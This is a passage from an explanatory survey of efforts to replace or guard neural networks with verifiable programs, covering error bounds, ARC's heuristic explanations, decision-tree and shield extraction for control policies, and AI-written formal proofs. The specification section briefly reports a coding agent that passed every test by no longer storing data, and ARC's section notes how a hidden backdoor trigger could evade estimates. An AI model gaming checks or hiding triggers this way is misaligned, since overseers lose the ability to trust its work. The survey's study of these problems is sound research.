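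Suppose we replace every block with a simpler surrogate, and surrogate $i$ differs from its block by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on any input. Each block can multiply the error it receives by up to $L_i$, and the replacement then adds up to $\varepsilon_i$ more. Following this through all $n$ blocks gives

$$\text{total error} \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\, L_{i+1} L_{i+2} \cdots L_n.$$

The result depends heavily on $L$. The table shows the bound for blocks that each have an error of 0.01:

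| Lipschitz constant | After 1 block | After 2 | After 3 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 41 |

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proves this theorem in Lean and tries to apply it to real language models. It produces a surrogate for each block, with a certificate that records how closely the surrogate matches the block. A separate program can recompute the figures and check that nobody has altered the files. Andric tested BlockCert on GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters.

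In every experiment, Andric made the surrogate by copying the block's own weights into a new format and running them with separate Python code. The surrogates are therefore not simplified programs, and any errors come from numerical differences between two implementations of the same block. The perplexity of a TinyLlama built entirely from surrogates differed from the original's by 0.00006, on a value of about 253. This shows that the copying worked, but not whether a simpler program would be accurate enough.

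The certificates also hold only for recorded prompts. For TinyLlama, these were one set of four short prompts (90 tokens in total) and another of ten harder prompts (251 tokens). The largest error on these tokens becomes the block's $\varepsilon$, but the theorem requires an $\varepsilon$ that holds for every possible input to the block. Andric acknowledges this limit and calls the guarantee empirical.

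Better values of $\varepsilon$ would not be enough, because the known Lipschitz constants are far too large. Andric calculated upper bounds between about 160,000 and 600,000 for five TinyLlama blocks. Part of that calculation is valid only within a small region of inputs. Even if every block had a constant of 100,000, the theorem would allow an error in the first of the 22 blocks to grow by a factor of $10^{105}$.

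Real errors grow much more slowly. In one experiment, Andric reduced the output of an MLP late in TinyLlama to about a third. This changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final internal vector by up to 42.23. The difference grew about tenfold over the six later blocks, or about 1.5 times per block, whereas a constant of 100,000 for each block would allow it to grow by a factor of $10^{30}$. As with structureless noise, the errors that occur are small, but nobody knows how to prove that much larger ones are impossible.

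### Heuristic explanations in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded from it that proof is the wrong goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to cover every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds a worst-case error term, and in a large network these terms add up until the bound is too loose to be useful.

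ARC also argues that it is generally hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, each digit from 0 to 9 appears to make up a tenth of the digits of π in the long run, but nobody had proved this when ARC wrote. Mathematicians believed it because they knew of no reason for one digit to be more common than another. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate based on the structure found so far and the assumption that there is no other structure. It is defeasible, meaning that the estimate may change if someone points out more structure.

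In the example of 1,000 unexplained terms, a heuristic explanation would treat the signs as unrelated and estimate a total of around 0.3. If someone then noticed that most of the terms were positive, the estimate would rise. ARC applied this approach to the transformers that find the largest number. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from any of the short proofs.

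If we don't require a proof, we need another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC proposes measuring the remaining surprise in bits. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each result is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This explanation adds one bit and leaves $256 \log_2(4/3) \approx 106$ bits of surprise, so the total falls to about 107.

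A better explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of the two must always be true. Specifying the matching gates takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. This explanation is also a proof, but ARC expects that for many behaviours the best explanation will not be a proof.

ARC has since adopted a more testable goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples. If the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, the algorithm is not allowed to conclude that the network usually outputs 1 unless it has a structural reason.

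The potential advantage is greatest for rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to find one, but an algorithm given the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately with about three million inputs in all.

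Such an explanation would not guarantee that the estimate is accurate. In the same example, if a hidden trigger makes all three conditions hold together, the probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A valid proof would have to rule this out, whereas a heuristic explanation assumes independence until someone finds the trigger. Its reliability therefore depends on how thoroughly people or algorithms have searched. ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the network during training, so that the explanation would reflect any backdoor that training introduced.

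ARC's conjecture also concerns error averaged over many questions about a network and, in one version, over many training runs, so an estimator could meet that standard and still be badly wrong about one particular network. The explanation might not help a person understand the network either, because ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC also does not require the algorithm to be able to check that the explanation is true. Engineers would get an estimate of how often the network misbehaves, but no program to inspect, verify or run.

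So far the approach works best on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers MLPs with random weights. Its algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the neurons one layer at a time, without running the network on any samples. For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after a ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$.

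ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because nobody had optimized the code. There is also a theorem that, for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The theorem bounds the average error over random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any single network.

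Training breaks the assumptions behind this method. The algorithm starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make specific, more complicated departures matter most. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on even a 432-parameter network from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026.

ARC's executive director describes the plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

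## Using the program in place of the network

A program that replaces a network doesn't have to behave identically to it, as long as the program meets its specification and performs well enough. Researchers tried this early on with control policies, the rules a robot, vehicle or game player uses to choose its next action. Control suits the approach because the safety requirement is often easy to write down (for example, a pole must not fall over), and equations from physics describe what each action will do.

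### A decision tree that imitates a network

Networks that control things usually come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase a score called the reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns such a network into a decision tree. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and ends in an action. Since each path has only a few comparisons, a solver can analyze the whole tree.

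A tree fitted only to records of what the network does will make some mistakes, and these lead it into states that the network never reached. DAGGER, an older algorithm, therefore runs the tree, looks up what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, adds those answers to the data and trains a new tree. It repeats this many times.

VIPER also takes into account that some decisions matter more than others. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the network, and let $V(s)$ be the total if the network chooses that action too. VIPER samples its training examples in proportion to

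$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is how much the worst possible action would cost. If a pole is upright and any push leaves time to recover, this is close to zero. If the pole is about to fall and the wrong push would lose 145 points of reward, the state gets a weight of 145.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that match accuracy, the share of states where a program picks the same action as the network, can be a poor guide to how well the program will perform as a replacement. The largest reward is down a side turning near the left end of the corridor, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The network goes left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left matches the network everywhere except at the turning, so it walks past the largest reward and gets nothing. Always going right earns nearly as much reward as the network, even though it disagrees with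 the network almost everywhere.

VIPER's trees did well on four tasks:

| Task | Tree size | Reward, tree | Reward, network | What the researchers proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | At five states, how much the state can change before the action does |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | 250 | 250 | It never loses (after a repair) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
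| Simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The first three rewards are the maximum possible, and the running robot lost about 4% of its reward. For Atari Pong, a tree trained with DAGGER alone needed 7,967 nodes to play perfectly. The Pong network took the screen image as input, but the tree took seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, so it replaced only the part of the network that chooses actions.

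The strongest proof is for simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom. Because a game can go on forever, the solver checks that a ball starting anywhere in the top half always returns there within 40 steps. If that holds, the same argument applies again from the new position, so the paddle never misses.

The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The researchers found that they could fix this by either adding one question at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, so the copying had introduced the fault, though Bastani and colleagues had no way of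 knowing whether the network failed on others. The proof about the repaired tree does not apply to the network.

The pole-balancing proof is much weaker, since it covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, although both earned perfect rewards. They got a provably stable tree only by training it to imitate a conventional controller instead of a network.

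### A program that guards the network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, kept the network running and used a verified program to overrule it when necessary. Their main example is a pendulum balanced upside down. Its state is its angle $\eta$ and its angular velocity $\omega$, and the extracted program is a single formula for the force to apply:

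$$\text{action} = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

If the pendulum leans right and is moving right, both terms push it back to the left. A random search found the two coefficients by trying to match the network's actions in simulated runs, with a heavy penalty for any run that became unsafe.

To prove the program safe, a solver looks for an invariant, which here is a region of states that contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state. From any state in the region, the program's action must keep the pendulum inside it. By induction, the program then keeps the pendulum safe for any number of steps.

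Sometimes the solver finds no invariant that covers all the starting states. The method then shrinks the set of starting states until it finds a formula and an invariant for the smaller set. Next, it picks a starting state that is still uncovered and repeats the process. For an oscillator with position $x$ and velocity $y$, the first formula was $0.39x - 1.41y$. Its invariant did not cover the starting state $x = 2.249$, $y = 2$, so the method found a second formula, $0.88x - 2.34y$, whose invariant covered the remaining starting states. The final program checks which invariant covers the oscillator's current state and applies the matching formula.

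Zhu and colleagues point out that none of this proves anything about the network, so they use the program as a shield. At each step, the shield uses the equations of motion to predict where the network's action would lead. If the predicted state is inside the invariant region, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield uses the program's action, which is certain to keep the system inside the region. The combined system is safe whatever the network does, provided the equations are accurate.

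They tested this on 15 control tasks, simulating 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. Eight of the networks failed at least once without the shield, and the shield prevented every failure. The table shows results for six of the tasks. The last two columns show the average number of steps the system took to settle, so lower is better.

| Task | Runs in which the network failed | Formulas in program | Times the shield stepped in | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
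|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 60 | 3 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 4 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 1 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 1 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield added between 2% and 10% to the running time, except on the oscillator with a filter, where it added 21%. Even there, it intervened on fewer than 2% of the steps.

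The program alone was slower to settle than the shielded network on all 15 tasks, taking 3.5 times as many steps for the self-driving car. This counts against the expectation that code can replace a network without loss, but the test covered only very simple code. Zhu and colleagues chose linear formulas because they wanted the program to provide safety and the network to provide performance.

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues support the idea that networks are valuable because they can learn. In one version of the pendulum task, the force had to stay between −1 and 1. The researchers could not train a linear formula for this version directly, despite many attempts at tuning. With a trained network as a guide, they quickly found one that worked.

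Both methods run the network, record its actions and fit something simpler to the record, without looking inside the network. The result may therefore work quite differently from the network it copies. MIPS and the transformer decompilers try to recover the network's own algorithm, which is much harder. That extra work may be unnecessary if the only goal is a safe controller.

Later researchers worked on making the copies smaller and easier to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argued that people can't follow the reasoning of a deep tree, even though a computer can list the rules behind any one decision. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields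 for Neural Policies* (2024) also used counterexamples to build shields, and noted that program synthesis for neural policies had received very little attention. The register automata that Hong and colleagues extracted in 2025 extend this approach to sequences of data.

### Checking programs that read strings

A controller chooses its action from a few numbers, whereas a program that replaces a transformer must read strings of any length. Jiang and colleagues built the first automatic checker for C-RASP, the language of counting programs. Their program for recognising balanced brackets has four rules:

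```
opens    = number of [ so far
closes   = number of ] so far
broken   = opens < closes
balanced = (broken has never been true) and (opens == closes)
```

On the string `[]][` it runs as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | [ | ] | ] | [ |
| Opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Broken | no | no | yes | no |
| Balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The string contains two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened.

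To check such a program, Jiang and colleagues translate it into Lustre, where each count becomes a running total:

```
opens = (0 -> pre(opens)) + (if input = '[' then 1 else 0)
```

Here `pre(opens)` is the value of `opens` at the previous symbol, and `0 ->` supplies a starting value. The other rules carry over almost unchanged. Lustre programs run forever, so the translation adds a marker for the end of the string and checks the program's answer only there.

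The program now moves from one state to the next, like the pendulum, and the model checker Kind 2 can try to prove facts about it by induction. Suppose we want to show that every string the program accepts has an even length. The invariant is that `opens + closes` equals the number of symbols so far. This is true before the first symbol, and each new symbol adds one to both sides. The program accepts only if `opens` equals `closes`, so the length of an accepted string is twice `opens`. If a claim is false, Kind 2 can return a string that breaks it. For example, `]]]` refutes the claim that every string with three closing brackets is balanced. No tool can settle every question about C-RASP programs, but Kind 2 settled many of those in the experiments.

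Jiang and colleagues learned their programs from 1,000 labelled strings for each language instead of extracting them from transformers. They used a search that involves no neural network and changes one rule at a time. The search keeps any change that reduces the number of mistakes or simplifies the program, and occasionally accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck.

They ran three experiments on 18 languages, with a limit of 300 seconds. In the first, the search had only the labelled strings. In the second, which produced the 15 smaller programs described earlier, it had a correct program and looked for a simpler equivalent. In the third, it had labelled strings and a partial specification, and Kind 2 had to prove that the new program accepts only strings that the specification allows. This third search succeeded for 11 languages. The table shows some of the results, together with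 parity, which no C-RASP program can compute:

| Language | Accuracy on new strings, from examples alone | Time to find a simpler equivalent | Time to learn within a partial specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 25 s | 70 s |
| Some a's, then some b's | 100% | 55 s | 19 s |
| Equal blocks of a's, b's and c's | 100% | 131 s | failed |
| Balanced brackets | 99.5% | 69 s | failed |
| Brackets up to 2 deep | 100% | 155 s | 117 s |
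| Brackets up to 12 deep | 98.0% | failed | failed |
| Parity | 82.5% | not tried | not tried |

"Failed" means that the search found no fully accurate program in time. For balanced brackets, the search used examples alone to find a program that was right on 99.5% of new strings. With a reference program and counterexamples from Kind 2, it found one that was proved right on every string, but this required someone to have already written a correct program.

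The reference program must also be correct. In the paper's appendix, the program printed for "at least as many a's as b's" tests for at least as many b's as a's. This is probably a labelling slip, but proving a program equivalent to that one would certify it for the wrong language.

### When AI writes the code and the proof

Michaud and colleagues needed a trained network to get their verified adder, but language models can now write both the code and the proof directly from a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) collects 12,504 formal specifications to test how well they do this, including one for adding two binary numbers of any length. If the checker rejects a model's answer, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

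Ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. On the simpler job of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Those results date from September 2025, and AI systems have since verified much larger programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures within weeks, with more than 100,000 lines of proof. According to de Moura (2026), a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving used Lean to produce the verified version of zlib described earlier. De Moura's *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026) reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems about it, and that de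 Moura wrote none of the code.

Progress was fast in 2026. In February, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) described a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents had written in two weeks, and said that AI could not yet prove it correct. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). Two of the project's researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had earlier worked on the compact proofs about small transformers.

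Nobody can read 180 million lines of proof, so trust in the proof depends on the checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels that can recheck a proof. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, although a compiler bug could still affect it. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), AI-generated Lean code needs some further tests before readers can rely on the claim that Lean has checked it.

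A proof also does not cover anything its theorem leaves out. *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break the verified zlib program. In 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory errors, but the test still found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which nobody had stated a theorem to rule out. The other was in the C++ runtime for compiled Lean programs, and the proofs assume this runtime is correct.

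For a task with a complete specification, extraction is now a roundabout way to get verified code. An AI can write the program directly from the specification, without training a network, and can choose an algorithm that is easy to prove correct. Extraction may still have an advantage when a network has learned something that nobody knows how to program or specify, or when people want to understand a network that will stay in use.

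An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook, with proofs that the translations were correct. Software generated the specifications automatically, because a correct translation is one that matches the original. A trained network could serve as the specification for its replacement in the same way. But this would require proving that P equals N, which researchers have done only for very small networks and parts of networks.

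### The missing specification

Writing a specification can be hard even in ordinary programming. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides a formal specification for each of 500 real problems that users had reported in Python software. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the problems without a specification and 95.1% when given the correct one. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

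One problem concerned a plotting library that cut off part of a chart. The specification for the repaired code requires the frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an enormous frame would pass. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives a real example of this kind of failure, in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data and still passed every test. When Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of their specifications by hand, they also found that a few had trivial solutions.

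Even with a good specification, Ma and colleagues face the same kind of gap that separates an extracted program from its network. The verifier checks a version of the code written in its own language, while users run a Python patch. To connect the two, Ma and colleagues compare the verified version with the repaired Python function on at least 100,000 generated inputs, and AI auditors look for differences. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

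In these examples, an engineer can at least recognise a correct answer and derive a specification from it. The specification for binary addition takes one line. A translation should mean the same as the original, but specifying this would require a formal theory of meaning in both languages. A chatbot should not help anyone build a weapon, but whether a reply does so may depend on what the reader already knows. Engineers could still prove that a chatbot always stops within a certain time or never prints certain strings. These properties are useful, but proving them would do little to show whether the chatbot's answers are true or safe.

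The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a popular software testing tool, applies this objection to guaranteed safe AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof that each sequence is safe for people. The speaker compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would not solve the problem either, because someone would still have to show that the model matches the world. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If that is right, people will keep running networks for those tasks, and verified code will not remove the risk.

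Other critics draw a similar lesson from existing uses of formal verification. Engineers formally checked part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This proved that the design was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail. Proofs about biology would be even harder. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a proof that a new virus is harmless would have to cover whole human bodies for years. These critics add that a proof about a machine's design is useful only if the actual machine matches it, and that checking this would take repeated physical inspections.

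Omohundro has replied that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Zhu and colleagues did this on a small scale with their shields, choosing simple formulas so that a solver could handle them. Omohundro also argues that the laws of physics relevant to everyday life are already known, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and safety rules. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone is not enough, and they want verifiers to use cautious estimates of facts that people must learn from data, such as the facts about human cells that determine whether a molecule is toxic.

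Omohundro's other reply is that the main goal is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. Tegmark and Omohundro had already suggested starting with problems that are much easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as ensuring that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

The 2026 results on open-source libraries make the infrastructure goal look realistic. But secure infrastructure does not make a chatbot safe, because a chatbot can do harm through the replies it is allowed to give. Critics make the same point about software in general. A proof can show that a program never overflows its memory, but it's much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server. That proof would need a model of every system the program might affect. A shield around a chatbot would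 have the same problem, because it would have to predict what each reply will lead to, and there are no known equations that predict a conversation the way equations of motion predict a physical system.

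## Whether larger networks contain short programs

Nobody can fully specify translation or conversation, so for these tasks, replacing a network with code depends on finding a program inside the network. This assumes that the network's behaviour comes from an algorithm, and that the algorithm is short enough to read and verify. Using the program to explain how the network works also requires assuming that the program is the only good description of the network.

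The first assumption is trivially true if any procedure counts, because a network's own arithmetic is an algorithm with billions of numbers. The useful version is that the network follows a general procedure, such as carrying digits, rather than separate rules that each cover some inputs.

### Testing for a known algorithm

*Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) tested this on small transformers that add 1 to a binary number. Theorists had already written a program for the task in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. For each column, the program retrieves the input bit, sets a carry to 1 if every bit further right is 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of the input bit and the carry is 1.

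The transformers had two layers and 403,840 parameters, and they learned to get every test answer right for numbers of 8 to 24 bits. To find out whether they used the three steps, Lu and colleagues swapped internal values between runs. Suppose the network adds 1 to 0101 and to 0011, and consider the second column from the left:

| Run | Bit | Carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
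| 0011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0101, with the carry from 0011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both ordinary runs output 1, so an output of 0 after the swap would be good evidence that the network stores a carry and combines it with the bit as the program does.

Nobody knows in advance where a network stores its carry, so the researchers used training to search for a direction in the network's internal vectors along which swaps had the predicted effect. They then tested that direction on 1,000 fresh pairs of inputs. For 16-bit numbers, swaps had the predicted effect 98% of the time for the bit, 96% for the carry and 97% for the output, compared with 50% for guessing. As predicted, the bit appeared in the first attention layer, the carry in the first MLP and the output in the second MLP.

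A search with this much freedom might find a suitable direction for any theory, so Lu and colleagues ran controls. When they changed the program's last step to a different logical operation, the score for the output fell to between 52% and 54%. An untrained network scored about 50% throughout. They also tried the directions from which an observer can best read each value, which identified the value at least 97% of the time. But swapping along these directions had the predicted effect only 68–82% of the time, so a network can contain information in a form that it does not use.

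For numbers of up to 16 bits, the training and test sets together contain every possible input, so perfect accuracy on both means that the network and the program always give the same output. But about one carry swap in 25 failed at 16 bits, so the network's steps match the program's only approximately.

The same architecture does not always learn the algorithm. A one-layer version scored only 61% on its weakest step. Recurrent networks of the same size did much worse, and the best got 7% of 16-bit answers right. Lu and colleagues explain this with a theorem that the number of states a finite state machine needs for the task grows exponentially with the number of bits. But even 24 bits require only about $2^{24}$ states, or 17 million. One of their recurrent networks had 223 hidden numbers, which at 32 bits each allow vastly more states, so training probably failed to find a solution that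 would have fit in the network.

These transformers did one task, and the researchers knew which algorithm to look for. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) describes an algorithm that nobody had supplied. A recurrent network learned it by trial and error while playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. The network plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another plan form. So networks can learn general procedures for tasks harder than arithmetic, at least when they train on a single kind of problem.

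### How language models do arithmetic

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and the method they learn is less tidy. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues described it as a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For 68 + 25, one neuron might boost answers between 80 and 100, another answers ending in 3, and a third answers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and only 93 meets all three conditions.

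*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that Llama-3 models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in symbols, words or Python code. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 100 to 500 neurons in each later layer were enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction if the attention heads and earlier layers were left intact. Among the shared neurons for addition, 808 responded to digit patterns in the answer, 596 to its remainder after division and 387 to its range, with some neurons in more than one group.

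They also looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. But both runs have the same correct answer, and the copied activity may already contain it. So the experiment is better evidence of where the answer emerges than of how the model computes it.

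Code that implemented these heuristics would be long. A short, correct multiplication program would not match the network. Llama-3-8B solved 1,899 of 2,520 multiplication problems written in symbols, so an equivalent program would have to reproduce its 621 mistakes.

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found more order, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, the model was adding 347 + 231, which equals 578. When the researchers replaced the activity of its units neurons with activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. For addition in Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%.

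These swaps changed the right digit far more often than the wrong ones, which is evidence of real structure. But many swaps failed to change the answer, and the groups together included about 60% of the MLP neurons in a typical layer of the smaller model. The main experiments also left out sums that require carrying, the step that links one column to the next.

Researchers still dispute how models handle carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models track the carry as a continuous quantity and round it with some noise, instead of manipulating discrete digits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication builds an explicit carry if its output has a space before each digit. The paper suggests that large models rely on heuristics because their training data never required systematic carrying. If so, whether a network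 contains a short program depends partly on its training.

A model may also use several methods for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit extracted from one variant of a task could describe the model poorly on another variant. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that exact computation and heuristics may coexist in one model. An extraction tool that assumes one program per task could then return a blend that describes none of the methods accurately.

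### How far tiny networks have been explained

A larger network is harder to explain even when its task is simple. ARC's AlgZoo includes recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so its task is to find the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs, and ARC can explain why. When the numbers are close, the network compares them using two coefficients that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so it errs on a thin wedge of nearly equal pairs. Studying the network also let ARC write weights by hand that always give the right answer.

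A network with 32 parameters reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers think they more or less understand it. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They have not managed to explain it fully, although parts of it are clear. Two of its 16 neurons, $a$ and $b$, approximately follow the rule

$$a' = \mathrm{relu}(a + b), \qquad b' = \mathrm{relu}(x - a - b),$$

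where $x$ is the new number. Together they keep the largest number so far. Both start at zero, and with inputs 3, 1 and 5 they proceed like this:

| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Three other neurons help compute the maximum of all the inputs except one particular input. If that maximum is lower than the overall maximum, the omitted input was the largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built version.

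ARC sets an unusually strict standard: an explanation must predict the network's accuracy from its structure, so it must account for the network's mistakes as well as its main method. The hand-built network would be enough for someone who only wanted a program for the task. But a program equivalent to the trained network must also reproduce its mistakes, and ARC got stuck on explaining those. The structureless noise that made the short accuracy proofs fail causes the same difficulty here.

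Other results in small networks also don't show that programs stay short as tasks get harder. The transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled had at most four layers. Somani's most accurate bracket circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 used all 144 attention heads.

### The argument from stored facts

Language models store many facts that do not follow from any rule, such as people's birthdays. A program that gives the same answers as the network to questions about these facts must also contain them in some form, however well it is written.

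A counting argument makes this precise. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but only $2^{n-k} - 1$ programs shorter than $n - k$ bits, because

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-k-1} = 2^{n-k} - 1.$$

Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one in $2^k$ strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than $k$ bits shorter than the string. For $k = 20$, that is fewer than one in a million. If a network has memorized a billion random bits, almost certainly no program much shorter than a billion bits can reproduce them.

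To measure how much a network can memorize, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which leaves nothing to generalize. Memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store

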